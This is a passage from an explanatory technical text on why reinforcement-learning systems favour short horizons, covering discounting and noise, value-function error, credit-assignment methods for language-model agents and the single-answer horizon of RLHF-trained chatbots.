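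Pardo and colleagues recognised this limit, noting that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. They recommended varied starting situations because a program that always starts in the same place may never reach the rest of the task. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes the same condition for robots that handle objects. Bootstrapping can make the estimate for a timed-out attempt more optimistic only if the robot also reached a later stage of that attempt in another one that succeeded. The method did best of those compared on the measure of successes and worst on the measure of failures, and the paper attributes both results to bootstrapping.

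Cut-offs can also hide a late benefit. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this with language models that gather information over up to ten turns. The experiment used only successful attempts and cut some of them off at turn 3. The more attempts it cut off, the less credit the early exploratory actions received.

Designers can avoid relying on the value function by letting episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how much longer. If no reward exceeds one point, the rewards that come n or more steps after the usual limit add at most γⁿ/(1−γ) to the return measured from that limit. This bound falls below one point after 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. A simulator can often run these steps quickly, but the tutor that trains in single afternoons can't speed up the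 months before the June exam. Its designers could still record other sessions throughout the year, including some just before the exam, and link them through a value function. They would need the exam marks, and a pupil's record in May would have to show some trace of how the pupil had worked in the autumn.

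## Why do designers shorten the horizon when they want long-run results?

Designers often train with a γ of 0.99 or less even when a simulator could run episodes of any length, and even when they judge the result by its total undiscounted reward. They do this mainly to reduce noise. A return over a longer horizon includes more rewards, each with some random variation, so the effect of any one action is harder to see.

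### How noise grows with the horizon

Suppose a program manages a warehouse and its reward at each step varies by chance. The *variance* σ² is the average squared distance of that reward from its mean, and its square root σ is the size of a typical fluctuation. If the fluctuations at different steps are independent, their variances add up. An undiscounted return over H steps therefore has a variance of Hσ². Discounting multiplies the variance of a reward n steps away by the square of its weight, γ²ⁿ, so in a long task the discounted return has a variance of

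σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

At γ = 0.99, the variance of the return is about 50σ², however long the task lasts. Without discounting, the variance for a 1,000-step task is 1,000σ², which is 20 times as much.

To find out which of two actions is better, designers can try each one in many episodes and compare the average returns. Suppose the true difference is δ. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of episodes per action is

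2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance/δ², or about 16Hσ²/δ² without discounting

If δ equals σ, this comes to 157 episodes at H = 10 and 15,700 at H = 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the 1,000-step task needs only about 790 episodes if the difference appears immediately.

Discounting makes a difference harder to detect if it shows up late. With a γ of 0.99, an effect at step 500 keeps 0.7% of its weight, while the noise from the first few steps keeps nearly all of its own. Detecting the effect would take about 18 million episodes with the discounted return, compared with 15,700 with the undiscounted return. The two methods need the same number of episodes when the delay is about 150 steps, so discounting helps only with effects that come sooner than that.

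Noise mostly hides one-off effects in long episodes. If an action changes the reward at every later step, longer episodes make its effect easier to detect, because the difference in returns grows in proportion to H while the typical fluctuation grows only with √H. Action A from the earlier example, with its penalty at every step from step 50 onwards, is about 940 points behind B after 1,000 steps. A handful of episodes would be enough to detect this difference even if σ were 10.

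These calculations assume that rewards at different steps are independent, but real rewards often aren't. For example, one dropped pallet can block an aisle for the next hundred steps. If fluctuations persist for the whole episode, the variance of the return can grow with H² instead of H.

### What a baseline removes from a policy gradient

In policy-gradient methods, noise in the return makes the updates noisy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, can be slow to learn.

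Suppose the tutor tosses a coin at each of its three exercises and the quiz always gives exactly its average reward. For each choice, training computes a *score*, the direction in which to change the policy to make that choice more likely. In the usual set-up, the tutor's score is +½ for a hint and −½ for showing the answer. Training estimates the gradient from one session by multiplying the score by the return. A hint is worth half a point more than an answer, so the true gradient for each exercise is 0.125. But returns average 4.75, so a single session typically gives an estimate of about +2.4 after a hint and −2.4 after an answer. Training would need about 1,480 sessions to reduce the uncertainty to half the true gradient.

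A *baseline* is an amount that training subtracts from the return before multiplying by the score. Subtracting the average return, 4.75, removes most of the noise, so the tutor now needs only 32 sessions. It does not change the gradient on average, because the positive and negative scores cancel out.

The average is the best constant baseline here because all the scores are the same size. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the general formula, which weights each return by the squared size of its score. For tasks that go on indefinitely, Weaver (2013) found in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as discounting weakens.

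A constant baseline cannot remove the noise from the other exercises. If a session had 300 exercises and each hint still added a point to the quiz, the tutor would need about 3,600 sessions to learn the same half-point advantage, even with the best constant baseline. Designers can reduce the noise further by ignoring rewards that came before the action and by using a critic, whose baseline depends on the current situation. Chance events after the action still add noise, and a longer task has more of them.

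A language model that gets a single outcome reward still has this problem, because its update multiplies that reward by the sum of the scores for every token. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that this sum varies more as the answer gets longer, like a random walk, and that the final reward scales every step of it. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also finds, under simplifying assumptions, that this source of variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Failed and wasted actions count as steps too, so an agent that takes many of them gets a noisier signal than the task requires.

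The noise can ruin a training run. Li and colleagues describe models that improve for hundreds of updates until the gradient suddenly surges and performance collapses. Many language-model methods use the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. This gives every answer equal weight, even though some contribute much more noise because their tokens have larger scores. Li and colleagues give those answers more weight in the baseline and recalculate it at each token. With four answers per prompt, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens.

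*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that shared baselines become inaccurate in long tasks that involve tools, because attempts that started alike end up in different situations. After ten actions, one attempt may have found the bug in a program while another has added a new one, so a single average poorly predicts the reward either can still get. The paper also states that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. With a pass-or-fail reward, this growth has to stop early because the variance is never more than ¼.

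Designers can also randomise the network's weights instead of its individual actions. *Agentic ESOpt* does this with evolution strategies, which run complete attempts with each randomly altered network and move towards the alterations that did well. The update then no longer sums a score term (the gradient of an action's log-probability) for every step. The paper does not claim that the total noise is independent of the horizon, since long tasks may still produce fewer successes to learn from.

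### Errors that build up in a value function

Designers can avoid much of the noise by bootstrapping, but this introduces *bias*, an error that remains however many episodes they average. Discounting also reduces variance but adds bias, because it cuts the noise from later rewards by giving them too little weight. Designers can also choose settings in between, for example with generalised advantage estimation, which blends observed rewards with estimates.

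The bias of a value function can grow with the horizon because each estimate serves as part of the target for an earlier one. Suppose every target is too high by a small amount ε. The error e in the estimates then settles where e = ε + γe, so

e = ε/(1−γ)

When a program calculates values from a flawed model of its environment, its estimates can be off by as much as 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves this worst-case bound. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error that is the same everywhere does not change which action looks best. But the tutor's choice depends on a difference of half a point, which uneven errors of several points would easily outweigh.

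*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests how serious this is, using a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start. The program loses a point at every step until the lock opens. With γ set to 1, the paper compares ordinary Q-learning, which bootstraps after every step, with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before it uses an estimate. On the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second.

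The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in four difficult simulated robotics tasks. Their programs learned from up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest one, which involved moving cubes. Enlarging the network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, was not enough either. Adding up more observed rewards before bootstrapping helped on many tasks, and dividing the route to a goal into subgoals helped on others. The only method that made real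 progress on all four tasks did both, but it did not master them all.

These remedies shorten the chain of estimates without requiring designers to care less about the final goal. Their drawback is that the observed rewards reflect the choices of whoever produced the recordings, and methods of this kind assume that those choices were nearly optimal over short stretches.

### When a shorter plan is a better plan

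A shorter horizon can help even a program that plans perfectly, if it learned how its environment works from limited data. Jiang and colleagues studied programs that build a model of their environment from observations and then choose the policy that would be best if the model were correct. Such a program can *overfit* when it looks far ahead, basing elaborate plans on coincidences in the data, much as a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers can do badly on a new one. It has fewer ways to go wrong if it looks only a step or two ahead.

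Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, by which the designers will judge the result, and γ the one that the program uses for planning. The loss is the largest amount, over all starting situations, by which the program's policy falls short of the best one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−q,

loss ≤ R(γ₀−γ)/[(1−γ₀)(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/q)/(2n)]

where R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the program has observed each action in each situation. P is the number of policies that could be best under the planning γ, for the given rewards and any possible behaviour of the environment. At γ = 0, P is 1 if there are no ties, since the program just takes the largest immediate reward. P can only stay the same or rise as γ rises.

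The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong γ. It equals R times the difference between the true effective horizon, 1/(1−γ₀), and the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), so it is zero when the two match. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with γ, mainly because (1−γ)² is in the denominator, and shrinks with more data.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the formula to random problems with ten situations, two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a true γ of 0.99. They estimated by simulation that P rises gradually from 1 to about 20. With those figures and q = 0.01, the bound comes to:

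| Planning γ | Cost of the shorter horizon | Whole bound, n = 10,000 | Whole bound, n = 100,000 | Whole bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 99 | 86 | 82 |
| 0.97 | 67 | 119 | 83 | 72 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 169 | 88 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 475 | 150 | 47 |

Of the values in the table, the best planning γ is 0.9 with 10,000 observations, 0.97 with 100,000, and the full 0.99 with a million. Between the extremes, the best effective horizon grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data about doubles it. Arumugam and colleagues say the full γ becomes best at about 900,000 observations, which agrees with the formula. They also say γ = 0 is best below 50,000, but with these inputs the formula gives a best γ of about 0.96 at 50,000.

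The bound is very cautious. No policy in these problems can earn more than 100 points, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 475 is uninformative. Even the best guarantee in the table, a loss of at most 47, took a million observations of each of 20 situation-action pairs. The bound is useful mainly for showing which way the best γ moves. Its figure for the loss from a shorter horizon is also a worst case. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

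The same pattern appeared in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of the same size and gave the program 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each. They judged its policies by the true γ of 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every problem, but its average stayed below about 0.65. Planning with the true γ therefore produced worse policies than planning with a lower one.

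They also tested a planner that had a correct simulator but could run it only a limited number of times before each move. A moderate planning depth gave the highest score, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, show that a program facing a series of related tasks can also plan further ahead as it accumulates experience from earlier ones.

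Designers can choose γ by holding back some of the data, planning with the rest, and checking which γ does best on the held-back part. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the results were close to those of the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that a small held-back sample can lead designers to overrate short-sighted policies, because it makes the environment look more predictable than it is.

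### The same steadiness without a lower γ

In machine learning, *regularisation* means discouraging extreme or complicated answers so that a system does not fit noise. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for temporal-difference learning, lowering γ is mathematically the same as adding a particular kind of regularisation.

Simple algebra turns the correction in the temporal-difference update, R + γV(S′) − V(S), into

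(γ/γ₀) × [(γ₀/γ)R + γ₀V(S′) − V(S) − ((γ₀−γ)/γ)V(S)]

The first three terms in the brackets are an ordinary update with the true γ₀ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty on the square of every estimate would. If γ₀ is 0.99 and the designers lower γ to 0.9, the pull is 10% of the current estimate. They would get identical estimates by keeping γ at 0.99, multiplying the rewards by 1.1, dividing the step size by 1.1, and adding this penalty.

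In small grid problems, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all the situations fairly evenly, and when the program moved slowly from one part of the problem to another. Uneven data reduce the benefit because the penalty applies only when the program visits a situation, so it has the least effect on estimates for rarely visited situations, which need steadying most.

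A standard penalty on the size of the network's weights worked about as well as discounting in these grid problems, though the two differed in some tests with more complex value functions. Arumugam and colleagues found another substitute, which was to keep the full γ but make the program plan as though some of its future actions would be random. The results closely mirrored those for discounting, and the program needed less randomness as data increased.

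This supports the view that short-sightedness is an engineering limit, since designers who lower γ only to control noise have other ways to control it. But the equivalence also means that a designer who leaves γ at 0.99 and penalises large value estimates can end up with a value function that ranks situations as if γ were 0.9. The trained system may therefore look less far ahead than one would expect from the γ in the code.

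### Are long horizons harder in principle?

The difficulties described so far are specific to particular methods. Theorists also study *sample complexity*, the number of episodes a method needs to find a policy within a chosen margin of the best one. Many of their results suggested that the horizon hardly mattered, which puzzled people who had seen programs struggle with long tasks. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the usual assumptions hid the difficulty, and in *Open Problem* (2018) they asked whether anyone could prove that longer horizons require more episodes without those assumptions.

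The suspect assumption was that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which makes each reward smaller and less noisy as the horizon H grows. The variance of one reward is then at most 1/(4H²), so the total variance of H independent rewards is at most 1/(4H), which also falls as H grows. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward to between 0 and 1, so that all of it can come at a single step, as in a chess game that rewards only a win. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow polynomially with H (in proportion to some power of H), even in problems with few situations and actions.

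Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020, as described in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021). The proof starts from a list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible problem of the given size. The list is enormous, but experience gathered with one policy can help to evaluate others, so the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the final result, that number grows with (log H)³, so going from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies it by 8, whereas even linear growth would multiply it by 1,000.

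This is possible partly because long episodes provide more information as well as more noise. In a problem with ten situations, an episode of 1,000 steps visits each situation 100 times on average, and each visit gives more evidence of what the actions do there.

The number of episodes needed also depends on how the reward is scaled. The figure of 15,700 was for detecting a difference of fixed size in a total that grows with the horizon. If the total always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes no more than about 390 episodes per action at any horizon. But in a million-step task that can give one point per step, a difference of 0.1 on this scale is 100,000 points. The theory allows the tolerated error to grow with the length of the task, so it does not guarantee that a program will detect a small effect in a long task.

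Li, Wang and Yang removed the remaining logarithmic dependence on the horizon. For a fixed number of situations and actions and a fixed accuracy, their method needs the same number of episodes at any horizon. However, that number grows exponentially with the number of situations. With ten situations and two actions, it is at least on the order of 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, before accounting for the required accuracy. The number of episodes the 2020 method needs still includes the logarithms, but it grows only polynomially with the number of situations.

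Both results apply to problems small enough to write out as a table of situations, and they count episodes but not the computation needed to search through the policies. A language model's situation includes all the text so far, so the number of possible situations grows very quickly as the task gets longer. The same situation also rarely occurs twice, which removes the advantage of repeated visits.

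An episode also still lasts H steps, and one that the program stops early counts as a full episode in the theory, so a constant number of episodes takes more time as the horizon grows. For tasks that a fast simulator can run, the open problem is how to get similar results with neural networks. Park and colleagues cite this line of theory when they ask whether errors must build up, and they leave the question open.

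## How can a late outcome be traced to the action that caused it?

Even if designers run long episodes, leave γ at 1 and average out the noise, training still needs a way to identify which action to reinforce. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from a limited amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

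Their usual example is an agent that has to pick up a key and, much later, use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Suppose that 100 steps separate the key from the door, and that early in training the agent picks up the key in 20% of episodes. It gets the reward in half of those episodes, and in 5% of the others because the door happens to be unlocked. Its overall success rate is then 14%. (These numbers are invented.)

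Credit assignment would be hard even if nothing happened by chance, because a reward after 100 actions doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Noise is a separate problem, since it would obscure an action's effect even if the agent made only one choice per episode. Each problem makes the other worse. If a training method can't separate the actions that matter from the rest, its estimate for each action picks up the variation that all the others cause.

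Sparse reward is a separate problem. If the agent never picks up the key and never finds the door unlocked, it has no success to learn from, and the problem is its exploration. Credit assignment begins once the data contain a success. Pignatelli and colleagues note that standard methods often learn little from a few isolated successes and do much better when training replays those successes more often. No one knows the lowest success rate from which a given method can learn, though this would be a good way to compare methods.

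The survey describes three features of a task that make credit hard to assign, the most obvious of which is delay. Sometimes the outcome is late because the agent still has work to do, as with the door. In other tasks, nothing the agent does in the meantime affects the outcome, and the learning algorithm has to ignore those actions.

Another difficulty is that few actions may affect the outcome, either because chance decides most of what happens or because only one rare sequence of actions reaches the goal. This problem is distinct from delay, though people often confuse the two. For example, a scratch card gives its result immediately, but the choice of card hardly ever matters.

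The last factor is the number of paths to the same outcome. If ten keys fit the door, no single key is essential, so each gets only a little credit. Having more paths makes success easier, but algorithms such as PPO tend to stop exploring after they find a few good ones. Their estimates for the other paths stay poor, which can hurt performance if the environment changes and the usual key is gone.

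### Credit that fades with time

Many methods assume the most recent actions matter most. An *eligibility trace* is a number attached to each action in each situation. It increases when the agent takes that action in that situation, and is then multiplied at every step by γλ, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. Whenever a reward or a new estimate differs from what the value function predicted, training corrects all the earlier estimates in proportion to their traces.

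Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which designers commonly use with PPO, applies the same idea to policy gradients. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation. GAE estimates it as

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δₖ is the temporal-difference error, R + γV(S′) − V(S), found k steps after the action.

Suppose the value function has learned nothing and gives zero everywhere. Every error is then zero until the door opens, so picking up the key gets credit of (γλ)¹⁰⁰. With typical settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is 0.002. An action ten steps before the door gets 0.54, about 250 times as much, even if the agent was only bumping into a wall. The learning signal is much more short-sighted than the objective, because credit halves every 11 steps, while γ alone would take 69 steps to halve it.

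A good value function removes this problem. If it has learned that having the key raises the agent's chances from 14% to 50%, the error when the agent gets the key is about 0.36. The action that caused this increase gets full credit for it, so credit no longer has to be passed back 100 steps from the late reward. But the value function has to learn about the key from that same late reward, and Park and colleagues found that errors accumulate in long chains of estimates.

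Pignatelli and colleagues think that crediting recent actions may be reasonable once a policy is good. But early in training, an agent may take hundreds of pointless steps between picking up the key and reaching the door, and all of them are closer in time to the reward than picking up the key. Setting both γ and λ to 1 stops credit from fading with time, but then every action gets the same credit for a reward at the end.

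### Three ways to jump the gap

Researchers in the late 2010s looked for ways to connect an outcome directly to its cause. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed moving the reward to the steps that made it likely. Their method has three stages:

1. A network with a memory, called an LSTM, learns from completed episodes to predict the final return at every step.
2. Each step receives a new reward equal to the change in that prediction.
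3. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference.

In a successful episode, a well-trained network might predict 0.14 at the start, 0.5 after the key and 1 when the door opens. The first step receives 0.14, picking up the key receives 0.36, and opening the door receives 0.5. Steps that don't change the prediction receive nothing. If the agent picks up the key but fails to reach the door, picking up the key still receives 0.36, and the steps that caused the failure share a penalty of 0.5.

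The new rewards in each episode add up to the original return, so the best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward is always zero. Training can then judge an action by its average immediate reward, without estimating future rewards.

The network can predict success from the open door alone and ignore the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the network the differences between successive steps, so it has to store the moment the agent picked up the key.

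RUDDER assumes that γ is 1 and every episode finishes. In one of its artificial tasks, an agent could earn small immediate rewards by running from a bomb or could first defuse it, which half the time paid 1,000 points at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned this task faster than the standard methods at every delay tested, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

The results on 52 Atari video games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave a higher final score in 29 games and a lower one in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The improvement was much larger in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*. The researchers also warn that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari tests the LSTM processed only 500 frames at a time.

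*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) compares the probability of an action under the policy with its probability given what happened later. Suppose that in 1,000 training episodes, the agent picked up the key in 200 and succeeded in 100 of those. It succeeded in 40 of the other 800. The probability of picking up the key is therefore 20% overall but 71% among the 140 successes, a ratio of about 3.6. Multiplying the average success rate of 14% by this ratio gives 50%, the success rate with the key.

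An action that makes no difference is as common among successes as it is overall, so the ratio of those two frequencies is 1 and the method makes the action neither more nor less likely. The calculation does not include the delay, so credit need not fade whether the outcome comes 100 steps later or 10,000.

The method assumes that a network can learn these hindsight probabilities in training. This is an ordinary prediction problem, in which the network predicts which action was taken from the situation at the time and a later situation. But the network needs examples, and a rare success provides few. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning from limited data as an open question, along with how to combine the method with a baseline. The method's main achievement was theoretical, and Pignatelli and colleagues count the method among those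 that provably reduce variance.

In temporal value transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent stores a compressed record of each step in memory and can retrieve it later. If the agent reaches a door and retrieves the record of picking up a key, training adds the value estimate at the door to the reward for picking up the key, without passing credit through the steps in between.

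This works if the agent retrieves the events that caused the outcome, but it may retrieve events that merely tend to come before success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that the transported value acts as an extra reward, so it may change which policy is best. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, RUDDER and temporal value transport consistently improved on temporal-difference baselines in experiments, though no one had proved that they assign credit better.

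### One score for every token

Most training of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 began from a much cruder rule. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt the advantage

A = (R − μ)/s

where R is its outcome reward, μ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to heat an egg and put it on a table, and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and every token in a failed one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If a successful attempt included a search through three empty cupboards, training reinforces that search as strongly as the heating. If a failed attempt found the egg at once but never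 heated it, training discourages finding the egg.

GRPO gives the first token as much credit as the last, so it is not short-sighted within an episode. The resulting mistakes in assigning credit partly cancel over many attempts, but a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a similarly blunt successor to RUDDER that spreads the return evenly over all the steps.

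Researchers have tested most of the finer methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *GiGPO* (Feng et al., 2025), an important early method, finds situations that several attempts reached and compares what happened after each choice. If the agent stood in front of the fridge in two attempts and succeeded only in the one where it opened the fridge, opening it gets more credit.

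### Credit for each step

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2019 method to language models as HCAPO. HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each of its earlier actions, so it doesn't need a separately trained network. It divides this score by the average for the attempt, multiplies it by the reward, and adds the standardised result to the GRPO advantage. Scoring the actions takes about 8% of the training time, because the model doesn't generate any new text. On WebShop, the trained agents finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

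HCAPO only approximates the original ratio. The 2019 method compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO compares the probabilities of different actions, all given that knowledge. An action that the model would nearly always take can therefore score well without having helped. HCAPO also can't pick out good steps in a failed attempt, because it multiplies the ratio by a reward of zero. Tan and colleagues caution that small models may judge their past actions poorly.

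GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes two advantages. One comes from the whole attempt, as in GRPO, and the other from comparing steps, as in GiGPO. The weight on the step-level advantage is

0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

where c measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to its average for that attempt. A response of average improbability gets a weight of 0.75, and one at least twice as improbable gets the full weight of 1. The reasoning is that the model's uncertainty often marks a point where it could have done several different things, so the choice may matter more.

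A control experiment supports this. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each attempt lowered the smaller model's success on ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the hindsight ratio. If each action always leads to the same next situation, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For the key, this is 0.5/0.14, or 3.6 as before. Training therefore needs only one number for each situation, its chance of success.

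To estimate these numbers, GraphHCA merges identical situations from all the attempts into one network of paths and works backwards from the successes and failures. It then compares actions that leave the same situation. A good step in a failed attempt can earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the situation it led to. Merging the paths discards their lengths, so Zhu and colleagues add a discount that makes detours less valuable, even though the task itself has no discount. The exact formula also requires that the chance of success depend only on the current situation, which may not be true when an agent's earlier steps affect what it does next.

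*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses long web searches, where the history can outgrow the model's context (the text it can process at once). The model periodically replaces the history with a summary that cites the most useful earlier steps. Self-Credit compares these citations across attempts, because giving every cited step more credit might teach the model to cite everything. A step gets a larger boost if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed one does, and no boost if both kinds cite it. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, it gets a stronger penalty.

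*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each attempt in two and has the model continue several times from the end of the first part. The first part gets credit according to how many continuations succeed, and training compares the continuations with one another. Training starts near the end of a successful example and moves the starting point backwards as the model improves. The method requires successful examples and an environment that can restart from the middle of a task.

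The table gives success rates in per cent, or accuracy for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web-search questions. Where a row covers two model sizes, the figures are in the same order as the sizes.

| Method | Task | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | New method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 72.8 and 77.6 | 87.0 and 91.4 | 14.2 and 13.8 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 56.8 and 66.1 | 68.5 and 73.8 | 11.7 and 7.7 |
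| GACA | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 72.8 and 77.6 | 96.9 and 98.2 | 24.1 and 20.6 |
| GACA | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 56.8 and 66.1 | 81.0 and 83.6 | 24.2 and 17.5 |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | two sizes | – | – | up to 24.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 and 32 billion | – | – | at least 8.5 and 5.6 |
| Split attempts | ALFWorld | 1.5 and 7 billion | 72.8 and 77.6 | 90.1 and 96.1 | 17.3 and 18.5 |
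| Split attempts | WebShop | 1.5 and 7 billion | 56.8 and 66.1 | 80.2 and 82.6 | 23.4 and 16.5 |

These gains probably overstate the effect of better credit assignment. The GRPO scores that HCAPO, GACA and the split attempts are compared with all come from Feng and colleagues' earlier experiments, not from new runs. The GACA researchers also trained the smaller model on ALFWorld with episode-level credit alone, in their own set-up, and it reached 85.9%. Against that control, GACA's gain is 11 points instead of 24. They trained only one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint.

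Self-Credit's figures are its margins over the strongest rival method tested. GRPO was one of the rivals, so the gain over GRPO is at least as large. But the test had only 83 questions, so a margin of 8.5 points is about seven questions.

Even so, 11 points is a large improvement from changing how training divides up the same rewards. It suggests that much of the difficulty of tracing outcomes within an episode is an engineering problem, at least for small models on tasks of up to 50 steps.

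### An outcome that has not happened yet

All of these methods redistribute an outcome only after it is known. RUDDER's rewards add up to the return of the completed episode, HCAPO includes the final result in its prompt, and Self-Credit compares successful attempts with failed ones.

Suppose every episode starts with the earlier choice between A and B but ends before A's penalties begin. RUDDER then correctly traces the immediate 10 points to A. Hindsight credit assignment links high scores to A because every high-scoring episode began with it, and GRPO gives those episodes a positive advantage. Better credit assignment would only make training settle on A, the wrong action, sooner.

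GAE and temporal value transport can also credit earlier actions with an estimate of future rewards, but training has to fit that estimate to rewards that occurred in some episode.

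## How far ahead does a chatbot trained on human ratings look?

Credit assignment only works for outcomes that fall inside an episode, and for many chatbots an episode is a single answer.

The standard way to train a chatbot is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Designers then fit a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, to many such choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is

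σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A response that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to make the following quantity large:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training began. The second term penalizes drifting from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

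OpenAI used this set-up for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The model writes one response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This is called a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a program sees a situation, makes one choice and gets one reward. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) count InstructGPT among the many RLHF methods that treat every task this way, including long conversations. The simplest way to do this with a conversation is to treat all the earlier turns as one long prompt and train only the last response. The chatbot then learns to take the conversation so far into account, but not how its reply will change what the user does next.

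Within an answer, the chatbot can learn to plan. Each token is an action, and the score for the finished answer usually counts in full for all of them, with γ at 1. Training can therefore reinforce an opening sentence because it leads to a better conclusion a thousand tokens later. (Generalised advantage estimation may still weaken the credit that reaches early tokens.)

The *training horizon* is the period after an action in which its consequences can still change the training reward. For a chatbot trained on human ratings, this is only the rest of the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on the user's next message, whether the advice worked, or how months of use affect the user's skills and relationships.

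If the fractions tutor were a chatbot trained in this way, each reply to the pupil would be a separate episode. The quiz would have no weight unless the rater happened to think about it, whereas even a low γ would give it some.

### Can raters supply the foresight?

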